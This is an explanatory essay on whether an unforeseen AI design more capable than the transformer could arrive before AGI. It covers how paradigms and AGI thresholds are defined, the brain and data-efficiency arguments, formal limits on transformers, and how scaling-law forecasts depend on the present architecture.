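# Whether an unforeseen, more capable AI architecture could appear before artificial general intelligence

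## What counts as a new architecture, and what counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The systems closest to it today are large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text and can write, program, reason and operate a computer. Nearly all of them use the transformer, an architecture Google researchers introduced in 2017. Most forecasts of AGI, and most plans for making it safe, assume that AGI will be a later model of the same general kind, but a different and more capable design that few people now expect could appear first. How likely that seems depends largely on how different a design must be to count as new and how capable a system must be to count as AGI.

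### How a present frontier model is made

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow AGI, describes the usual recipe, which starts from the transformer. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier positions into every position, in proportions that depend on the content, and a smaller network then transforms the result. The last layer yields a probability for every token that could come next. Because attention compares each position with all the earlier ones, the computation it requires grows with the square of the length of the text.

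What the network does with its input depends on its weights, the billions or more of adjustable numbers inside it, which begin at random values. Pretraining gives them useful ones. The developer runs human text through the network and repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the error of its predictions. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, that error is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

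the sum, over all the tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half costs about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6.

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of well-followed instructions and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Genewein and colleagues note that over the past year these later stages have started to match and overtake pretraining in the amount of compute they use.

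Using the trained model takes additional compute. The model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and the software around it may sample several answers and search among them, fetch documents, or run code. None of this changes the weights, which the developer froze at the end of training, so whatever the model works out in one session is lost to the next unless something outside the network keeps a record. OpenAI's coding tool Codex does this for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model can keep notes there when its context window (the text it can take in at one time) fills up, and can search earlier windows. This is a kind of memory, but it doesn't change the weights, and the recipe still lacks continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after the main training has ended.

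### Architecture, design and paradigm

People use "new architecture" loosely for changes of several sizes. Strictly, an architecture is a model's parts and the way information flows between them. The question is better asked about designs, meaning an architecture together with its training method, because either can change without the other. A developer could keep the transformer but replace pretraining on text with reinforcement learning from the start, which Genewein and colleagues count among possible paradigm shifts. Another developer could replace the transformer but still train the new model on next-token prediction, and users might notice little beyond lower prices.

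A paradigm is broader still. It is the set of ideas, methods and skills that researchers use to produce one design after another. Two Google DeepMind papers define its limits very differently.

Genewein and colleagues use "current paradigm" to mean the recipe above. They report a fairly broad consensus that the recipe as it stands will not reach human-level AGI, and they divide possible changes to it into evolutions and paradigm shifts. Evolutions include near-unlimited context, working memory, continual learning, and training for robust decisions in interactive environments. They hold that some of these will be necessary for AGI. Paradigm shifts are completely new architectures or optimisation procedures. The examples they give include spiking neurons on brain-inspired chips, analog computing, and explicit world models, which represent how an environment behaves. They expect shifts to come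 mainly when evolution of the current paradigm reaches its limits, and they consider the content of such shifts nearly impossible to predict.

This border is partly sociological. Genewein and colleagues class a topic as an evolution when a large and active community already works on it with frontier-scale models, so an idea could move from one category to the other simply by attracting researchers and money. State-space models such as Mamba and S4 are structurally a new architecture. They replace attention, the transformer's defining part, with a running summary of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless discuss them among the evolutions, and they include world models in both categories.

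Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out DeepMind's safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* and define the current paradigm much more broadly. Their definition rests on three foundational ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and making learning and search more efficient through algorithmic innovations. The transformer is not part of the definition. One of their model cases is AlphaGo, a Go-playing system that predates the transformer and combined deep reinforcement learning with search during play. Their examples of what would fall outside the paradigm are mind uploading and systems that make minimal use of learning, such as the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s. The plan assumes that the paradigm, in this broad sense, will remain the dominant approach for the foreseeable future, which they defend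 with six claims about inputs, incentives and the lack of mature rivals.

Some of the cases that divide the two definitions need explaining. A mixture of experts is a model with many sub-networks, only a few of which run for any given token, so the model can grow without a matching growth in computation. JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture proposed by deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, predicts an abstract representation of the missing part of its input, such as the next stretch of a video, rather than every pixel or word. Brain-like AGI is safety researcher Steven Byrnes's term for a future AI that learns by the same principles as the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that the cortex runs a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, and that an AI built on it would reach human-level understanding from scratch, whereas language models get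 most of their power from imitating human text. Whole-brain emulation, or mind uploading, would copy the structure of an actual brain into software.

Genewein and colleagues classify the first three cases in the table, and Shah and colleagues classify the last. The other entries are inferences from the two definitions.

| Case | What changes | Genewein and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
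| Mixture of experts | Which parts of the network run for each token | Inside the paradigm, as an aid to scaling | Inside |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Training after pretraining | Inside, as part of the present recipe | Inside |
| State-space models | A running summary replaces attention | Evolution | Inside |
| LeCun's JEPA | The target of prediction and the model's picture of the world | Unclear: a shift if it brings in explicit world models, an evolution if it only supplements existing models | Inside |
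| Brain-like AGI | Both the architecture and the way of learning | Paradigm shift | Probably inside, because it learns, though it fits the idea of scaling badly |
| Whole-brain emulation | A copied brain takes the place of training | Paradigm shift | Outside |

Brain-like AGI is the most important case. Byrnes guesses that a single consumer gaming chip could train such a system to human level. If he is right, the second of Shah and colleagues' three ideas would describe the system well, but the first would hardly fit, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the current paradigm had ended. Byrnes expects some to reply that his new paradigm would be "just" another kind of machine learning. He rejects the word "just" because learning algorithms can differ enormously in what they achieve with the same compute.

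The DeepMind definition is so broad that a learner sharing almost nothing with a language model could replace the transformer without breaking the assumption of continuity. That makes the assumption easier to satisfy but less informative. Shah and colleagues focus their plan more narrowly, on foundation models (today's large general-purpose models) that acquire their capabilities by gradient descent. The distinction drawn by Genewein and colleagues is fuzzy, but it is more useful for asking whether an unforeseen design could appear, because it allows the answer to be yes.

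### Where AGI begins

Whether a new architecture could appear before AGI depends partly on what counts as AGI, and researchers set very different thresholds. Transformer models may already meet a low threshold, in which case it is too late for a new architecture to come before AGI. Under a higher threshold, AGI may still be years away.

The most widely used scale comes from *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). A general system is "Competent" when it performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" (formerly "Virtuoso") at the 99th, and "Superhuman" when it outperforms everyone. The comparison group for each task is people with the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. The scale includes metacognitive tasks, such as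 learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but excludes physical ones.

Morris and colleagues argue that AGI should be defined by capabilities, not processes. A definition that required brain-like machinery would rule out the transformer from the start. Their scale allows any mechanism, though frozen weights make it harder for a system to meet the requirement to learn new skills.

The two DeepMind papers on paradigms use different levels of this scale. Genewein and colleagues mean Competent AGI, while Shah and colleagues plan for Exceptional AGI. A new design that appeared after the first median-level system but before the first 99th-percentile one would therefore come after AGI by the first paper's standard and before it by the second's. Definitions from outside DeepMind vary as widely. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent" best captures many of the older definitions,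 but they match the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", to "Exceptional".

It is also hard to tell when a system has reached a given level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the levels form a structured space with no single threshold, and that a test for them exists in principle but how to carry it out has not been specified. Morris and colleagues decline to set the share of tasks that a system must pass, saying only that it will probably be very high and below 100 per cent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind proposal, would score systems on ten cognitive faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition. It also changes the comparison group to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary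 education. For a specialised skill such as programming, that is a much lower bar than the median programmer. Burnell and colleagues also find large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and conclude that present benchmarks cannot reliably show how systems compare with people.

Byrnes defines AGI by what it can accomplish rather than by a percentile. In his sense, an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human intervention. The test is whether a system, or a group of systems, can carry out a long, open-ended project without someone assigning the next task. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has also used a billion dollars as his mark, but his test is far easier. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he declared AGI achieved under a definition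 that an agent could meet with one briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Claims that AGI is here multiplied with GPT-6 Astra. Huang said that it had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. The evidence for the model's ability is still strong. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must infer the goal and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that it needed 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level, on average, than human solvers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs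 the benchmark, cautions that closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-endedness of the real world and that a full score does not prove AGI. The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores came from changing the software around the model, with the same network inside.

OpenAI reports that Astra completes 72.6 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer work, at roughly 40 minutes each, against 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Genewein and colleagues list other achievements of recent systems, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Few skilled adults could do either. They also name continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as clear practical limits of today's models.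 *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives a longer list of missing abilities, including metacognition, cognitive flexibility and the updating of knowledge, but that list dates from March, and Astra's results in unfamiliar environments have since weakened the case that flexibility is missing.

2026 systems reach the Exceptional level or better in parts of mathematics and programming, and it is easy to argue that they qualify as Competent AGI. They have not been shown to be Exceptional across most cognitive tasks, and the most obvious gap is lasting learning. They are further from passing Byrnes's test. Success on a benchmark of 40-minute office tasks is weak evidence that a system could run a firm for years, as Huang concedes in his own odds on Nvidia.

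Sceptics object to the lower thresholds. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a February 2026 reply to a *Nature* essay that declared AGI achieved, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that recent redefinitions have weakened it to benchmark scores or economic output. They are right that if the threshold keeps falling, the transformer will reach AGI first by definition. But if the threshold rose after each success, AGI would never arrive, and a new architecture would always have time to appear first. Their further argument that language models only approximate intelligence statistically is about process, which a definition based on capabilities sets aside.

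AGI may also not arrive on a single date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will stay exceptional in some domains and weak in others, and that dangerous capabilities will precede AGI under any definition. In that case, a new architecture could appear after AI has become exceptional at mathematics but before it can manage a company well.

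### The four conditions

An event answers the question with a yes only if the design is new, unexpected, more capable, and here before AGI.

"New" here means what Genewein and colleagues call a paradigm shift, a fundamentally different architecture or way of learning. Mixtures of experts and transformers with longer memory don't qualify. Whether continual learning qualifies depends on the method. Updating a transformer's weights during use would be an evolution, but a learner that never separates training from use might be a paradigm shift.

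"Unexpected" is harder to define, because it depends on whose expectations count. LeCun has argued publicly for JEPA, and writers have discussed whole-brain emulation for decades, so if either succeeded, it would surprise the many people who bet on language models, but it would not be unforeseen. Brain-like AGI is an intermediate case, because Byrnes expects that kind of system but nobody knows the algorithm. No table can include a design that no one has described, so the case that one could appear has to rest partly on the general argument about mind space, the set of all possible minds.

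A design is "more capable" if it achieves more than the transformer with the same compute and data, or if it can gain abilities that the transformer cannot reach at any feasible scale. Byrnes cites a precedent for the first case. In 2020, researchers plotted performance against model size and compute and found that transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, followed different curves. A design does not qualify if it is merely new, or if it lowers costs too little to make any new ability possible.

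Timing depends on the chosen threshold and on what counts as a design's arrival. Genewein and colleagues treat paradigm shifts chiefly as a route from AGI to superintelligence, and a shift on that route would come too late to count as arriving before AGI. They add that a paradigm shift may be recognisable only at sufficient scale, which takes money and engineering that an untested idea rarely attracts. A design could therefore be published years before anyone learned what it could do. For forecasts and safety plans, the date that matters is when the design is first shown to outperform the transformer.

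## Whether a better design exists to be found

A new design can overtake the transformer only if a better one exists. Nobody can point to an undiscovered design, so the case for its existence is indirect. It draws on the variety of possible minds, the example of the human brain, the small amount of data from which people learn, and proofs about what a transformer can compute. But there is also evidence that quite different architectures end up with much the same abilities when trained on the same data, which weakens the case.

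### The size of mind space

In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which called for more systematic thinking about minds, informed by research on animals and computers. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote (quoted in Ball, *The Book of Minds*, 2022). Sloman rejected the idea of one major boundary between things with minds and things without. According to Mind Matters' *AI expert*, he thought the space of possible minds has many discontinuities.

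Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later drew a map of possible minds in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). He put all human minds inside a tiny dot, because humans are one sexually reproducing species with one brain architecture. Two AI designs need not resemble each other in that way. He noted that a trillion bits can describe about 2 to the power of a trillion different minds. Each is a possible counterexample to a claim that all minds do something, and a possible example for a claim that at least one does. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treated minds as software and argued that there are infinitely many.

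Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute that mind-like systems are a tiny cluster among possible intelligent systems. Minds evolved to guide organisms through life, so they exist continuously, learn from individual experience and pursue goals in the world. An engineered system needs none of these traits. A coordinated pool of AI services could do theoretical physics or design spacecraft even if no part of it resembled a mind. This gives researchers more kinds of design to explore, although a pool of services that all ran on transformers would only be a new way of organising the present design.

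These arguments establish that many designs are possible, but not how hard it is to find a better one. Let N be the number of possible designs and M the number that outperform the transformer. Someone who tried designs at random would need about N/M attempts to find a better one. If N and M both double, the search is no easier, and if N grows but none of the extra designs outperform the transformer, it is harder. An infinite N doesn't help either, because adding idle lines to a program produces endless new programs with no new ability. A commenter on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of Yudkowsky's essay distinguished the practically boundless set of possible AIs from the set that people could discover in the near term.

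AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, is an extreme example from the theory of ideal learning. It considers every computable explanation of its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, regard this kind of "Universal AI" as the well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence. In that sense, a better design than the transformer has existed on paper for years, but no machine can run it because AIXI is uncomputable.

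Researchers mostly modify what already works, which succeeds when good designs lie a few small changes apart. If Sloman was right about discontinuities in the space of possible designs, gradual improvement won't reach some good designs, which would make them hard to find and hard to foresee.

### The brain as an existence proof

The brain is evidence that a better design can be found, because evolution found it. Byrnes describes the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that begins in a random state. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. The instructions for the whole brain fit in a small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people used this one design, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection to life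 on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and the simulations that support some of those theories are highly simplified. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which language models lack and which someone will eventually discover.

The human genome could easily hold instructions for brain development and learning that are far more complex than the program that trains a transformer. It has about three billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each, and only part of that concerns the brain. This is far too little to list some 150 trillion synapses individually, so most of the detail in an adult brain must come from development and learning. The genome is therefore better compared with the transformer's training program, which can be a few hundred lines long, than with its trained weights.

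Evolution also had hundreds of millions of years to search. Each animal's life served as one trial, and selection tuned the drives, such as hunger, pain and curiosity, that steer what a brain learns. Some of those drives may be simple enough for researchers to rediscover, but others may need so much tuning that a developer would have to repeat part of the search. Byrnes points out that the short time since humans split from chimpanzees limits how much could be unique to humans. That limit doesn't apply to the older design the two species share.

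People with modern brains lived for a very long time without science. Many generations developed it by teaching one another and leaving records. The brain's design made this possible, but a single copy of the brain's algorithm, running alone, might achieve much less.

The brain's way of learning also might not work better than current methods on a computer. Neurons have to learn from local, noisy and slow signals. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, sends exact error signals back through every layer. Graphics chips do this very well, but brains almost certainly can't. The biologically plausible substitutes tried so far do not match backpropagation on large models.

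The brain proves that some physical system can do everything people do, including learning for a lifetime and running a company, but it doesn't prove that a transformer can't. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he believes language models will never do all of this, but he declines to argue for it. Elsewhere he has given part of a reason, which concerns continual learning. If a language model trains on unfiltered text sampled from its own probabilities, the training changes nothing on average, because the model already predicts that text as well as any model could. If the model first thinks hard and then trains only on its conclusions, Byrnes expects it to lock in its mistakes and build further mistakes on them. That danger is real where nothing outside the model can correct its mistakes. It is much smaller in mathematics, programming and experimental science, where a proof checker, a test or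 a measurement can reject a wrong conclusion before the model trains on it.

Byrnes responds to the objection that, with so much money at stake, someone should have found any core of intelligence by now. He points to ideas that were simple in hindsight but still came late, such as wheels on suitcases and Judea Pearl's framework for causal inference, and to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize. He concedes that such late breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. His examples show only that a simple answer could exist despite the long failure to find one.

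### How much data a learner needs

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 12 or 13, on a generous estimate. Among recent open models, developers trained Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 on about 15 trillion tokens each, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, but even the smallest of these figures is more than 100,000 times what the child hears. This gap could mean that the brain uses a far better learning algorithm.

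The comparison leaves out most of what a child takes in, but abundant sensory data can't be the main reason that people learn so much from so few words. The retinas send the brain roughly 12 million bits a second, after correcting for the overlap between the two eyes. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds before the age of 12, which comes to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. Forty trillion tokens of text, at about four bits each, hold 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this measure the child receives about 15 times as much data as the model. But much of the visual data is redundant, and Byrnes points out that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as intelligent as anyone else.

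People also bring knowledge to each new task. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that objects no longer looked like what they were. Players finished the ordinary version in under two minutes but needed more than twenty when the main visual cues were hidden. A network that starts from random weights faces something like the altered version every time. A fairer comparison would use a trained language model, which can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its context window. Unlike a person, though, the model doesn't keep the skill after the session ends.

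Size may explain some of the difference as well. The "Chinchilla" scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, relates a language model's loss L to its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the error that no model can remove and A, B, α and β are positive constants fitted to experiments. A larger model needs less data to reach a given loss, and the brain has more synapses than present models are likely to have weights. But a larger N shrinks only the middle term. If D stays at 100 million words, the loss can never fall below E + B/D^β, however large the network grows. On this formula, size can't make up for a shortage of data on the scale of the child's. The comparison is only a loose one, because people are worse than language models at predicting the next token and children are learning other things.

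Better algorithms have already narrowed the gap in some settings. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of how a game behaves and uses it to plan before acting. After about two hours of play per game, its median score on 26 Atari games was 1.29 times the human baseline, though it scored below that baseline on 11 of them. In *Private Eye*, which requires long exploration for rare rewards, it scored 100, while people scored about 70,000. For text, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining teaches a model to write new documents related to those in its corpus, then adds them to the training data. This produced up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have brought.

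Such methods usually save data by using more computation on each example. Developers have had little reason to do this, because new text was easy to get. So the gap in data efficiency is weak evidence for the kind of design Byrnes expects, which would save both data and computation.

One version of the comparison still holds after these corrections. Byrnes asks what would happen if a general learning algorithm spent the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then had 30 hours of driving practice. He argues that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because otherwise the makers of self-driving cars would have taken that much easier route. Hardware may be part of the explanation. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, room for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, and the brain has thousands of times more synapses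 than that. This explains why such a driver might not fit in a car, but nobody has built one in a data centre either. Something is missing from present methods. The data gap alone can't show whether it is a new design, or a learned world model and continual learning added to the old one.

### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

Some limits hold for a transformer whatever data it trains on. One way to study them is to compare the transformer with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. A transformer processes all positions of a text at once, in a fixed number of layers, so a longer text makes the computation wider but no deeper. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows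 only with the logarithm of the input length, a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reproduce a single pass. Its gates need only check whether enough of their inputs are on. The problems that such circuits can solve form the complexity class TC⁰.

A person given a row of five cups and a long list of instructions for rearranging them could find the final order by following the list one instruction at a time. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this problem with the 60 rearrangements that mathematicians call A₅. For long enough lists, no circuit of fixed depth does better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. More training can't remove this limit, because it holds for every possible setting of the weights.

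The weakness comes from the property that made the transformer successful. Its layers handle all positions at once, so developers can spread training over thousands of chips. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as easy to run in parallel would have similar limits, which would apply to many of the transformer's successors. Their proof concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a real model may do well on short ones. Many of the consequences also rest on unproved conjectures that certain classes of problems differ from one another. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate AI refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, another conjecture in the field, but refuting it would not by itself overturn the conjectures needed here.

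Written reasoning, known as chain of thought, loosens the limit a great deal. Each new token goes back in as input, so every token adds another pass to the sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps, under some technical assumptions about attention and normalisation:

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
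|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory |
| About n | Every problem that needs only a fixed, finite memory (the regular languages), and some others |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last row covers most problems that people would ordinarily call tractable. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey the later results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) and find the same divide between transformers with and without a chain of thought.

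Experiments support this. He and his colleagues trained small transformers on rearrangement problems with 8 to 128 items. Models that wrote down the running result after each item solved problems of every length, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased the writing. The team then erased the reasoning of open reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing them. It seems that the model has done the difficult computation by the time it finishes writing, and the last pass only has to read off the answer.

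Under the formal limits, a transformer may therefore still be capable of long sequential reasoning, but it has to use a lot of computation to do it. Each step takes a full pass through the network, and only one token returns from the top layer to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 65,000 entries, that token carries at most 16 bits. A design that passed a richer internal state from step to step might do the same work in fewer steps, but people could then no longer check the reasoning by reading it.

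Newer recurrent layers go some way towards this. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use one called Gated DeltaNet, whose memory is a grid of numbers S that changes with each token t:

S_t = S_{t−1} α_t (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ.

Here k_t, a vector of length one, gives a direction in the memory, and v_t is the new content to store there. The number α_t, between 0 and 1, makes old content fade. The bracket multiplies the old content in that direction by 1 − 2β_t, which can be negative because β_t also lies between 0 and 1. A token can therefore flip the sign of a stored value instead of only weakening it, which lets the layer track whether a switch is on or off through a long series of flips. The layer still trains in parallel, so the trade-off that Merrill and Sabharwal described leaves some room for improvement. But its memory has a fixed size, and purely recurrent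 models are poor at copying or recalling long passages. A hybrid keeps some attention layers for this, and Merrill and colleagues prove that it can solve problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

### Whether data matters more than architecture

*Olmo Hybrid* also tests how much such an advantage is worth in practice. Merrill and colleagues took Olmo 3, an open transformer with about 7 billion weights, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. They kept the size and training recipe as close as they could and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer tokens.

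The finished models nevertheless performed similarly. After a second stage of training, the hybrid scored 61.2 in mathematics against the transformer's 59.8, and 32.9 against 32.1 in programming. It led by about three and a half points on multiple-choice questions in science and technology, and six and a half on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The two tied on one of the programming tests that the Olmo 3 team had not used during development. They differed most clearly on long texts. On a test with 64,000 tokens of context, the hybrid scored 76.9 against 70.9 when both used the same method for extending their context, and 85.0 with a different method.

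Halving the data needed for a given result is a substantial saving and shows that the standard transformer is not the best possible architecture, but it is small beside the 100,000-fold gap between a model and a child. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, so ordinary progress produces a comparable saving in seven or eight months. They add that this progress has come mostly from many incremental changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer.

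Architectures with similar scores could still work differently inside. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that neural networks become more alike inside as they grow more capable. They found that the larger vision models and language models are, the more closely they match in which things they represent as similar, even though one kind learns from images and the other from text. If that pattern holds generally, the world and the data determine much of what a network learns, and the architecture mostly affects how quickly it learns and how much computation it needs.

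But architectures do not always converge. LSTMs scaled differently from transformers, and the number of sequential steps determines whether a model can solve the rearrangement problems at all. The comparison between the Olmo models is also narrow. Both learned to predict the next token of the same human text, so it isn't very surprising that they learned similar things. Their similarity is a reason to doubt that a new architecture would transform AI if it kept the usual data and training. It is much weaker evidence against a design that learned in another way, such as continually from the results of its actions in the world, because neither Olmo model did that.

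## How forecasts build in the present design

To estimate when AGI will arrive, forecasters need a measure of progress they can project forward. Many of the best-known forecasts use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the computation, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. This measure combines hardware, spending and research, but it also makes the forecast date depend on the designs on which researchers measured past progress.

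### From yearly growth to a date

Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying three factors. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms achieve about 3 times as much with each unit of computation. This gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be conservative. Tenfold growth each year would multiply effective compute by ten billion over ten years.

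A date also requires a threshold. If effective compute has to grow by a factor G before AGI is possible, and grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

T = log G / log g.

Suppose that AGI needs 100,000 times today's effective compute, a figure invented for illustration. At tenfold growth the wait is five years.

The factor for algorithms is the least certain of the three. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of about a 10-fold gain a year from better algorithms and data together, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Replacing the 3 in the product above with 2 lengthens the wait to 5.7 years, and replacing it with 50 shortens the wait to 2.2 years.

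The threshold is even harder to measure. Some forecasters have based it on estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. Others extrapolate current models' scores to a chosen level, which works only if future models improve with compute as current ones do.

### One scaling law for each family of designs

Researchers obtain scaling laws, such as the Chinchilla formula, by fitting curves to experiments with particular kinds of model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers and found that the loss L fell with training compute C as

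L = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Despite this regularity, the same paper contains evidence that the curve is not a general law of learning. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, the transformer's predecessors, on the same text. With the same number of weights, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but they fell behind on later tokens. A forecaster in 2016 who had only LSTM curves would have underestimated what networks of a given size could soon do.

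The comparison used model size, so it does not show how much computation the transformer saved. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured that directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using small models of 1.6 million to 29 million weights. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended both models' scaling curves to the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2017, the gap grew to about 77 times. The gap grew with scale because the transformer's curve was steeper. Its slope stayed almost the same when they removed four later refinements from the modern transformer.

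*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) points out that earlier scaling studies each used a single implementation of the transformer, so their agreement is weak evidence about other designs. However, Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies in which changing the architecture or training method barely changed the slope, and theoretical work that attributes the slope mainly to the data. Designs that change the slope may therefore be rare, though one has already appeared.

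### How far a new design would move the date

A new design could affect this kind of forecast either by saving the same proportion of compute at every scale, which would shift the whole curve sideways, or by changing the curve's slope.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a design that needs a hundredth of the compute has the same effect as two years of growth, however far away the threshold is. If all other algorithmic progress stopped, effective compute would grow by a factor of only 3.75 a year, and the same hundredfold gain would equal about three and a half years of growth.

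A change of slope matters more as the target becomes more demanding. Suppose the reducible loss, the part that better training can remove, falls in proportion to C^−a, where C is compute. Halving that loss then takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute. The table uses invented exponents to compare two designs that perform equally well today.

| Target for reducible loss | Compute needed if a = 0.05 | Compute needed if a = 0.06 | Time saved at tenfold yearly growth |
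|---|---|---|---|
| One half of today's | About 1 million times today's | About 100,000 times | 1 year |
| One quarter | About 1 trillion times | About 11 billion times | 2 years |
| One eighth | About 10^18 times | About 10^15 times | 3 years |

A small difference in the exponent saves another year each time the loss halves. But the new design might at first need ten times as much compute as the old one to match today's performance. It would then draw level only when the loss had halved, after about six years of compute growing tenfold a year. Until then, every comparison at equal compute would favour the old design.

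Both calculations assume that the new design, like the old one, gets better at predicting text as it is given more compute. A system that learned continually from its own actions might be far better at running a company without being any better at predicting text. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, expects the next paradigm to need very little compute to reach AGI and not to depend on training data for its abilities. If so, the threshold that forecasters derive from language models would be wrong, and the date would depend on when someone found the algorithm.

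### Where past efficiency gains came from

The algorithm factor summarises past discoveries, and researchers disagree about how many it represents. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency increases tenfold each year, which would mean a million-fold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. But both models are transformers, and they do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

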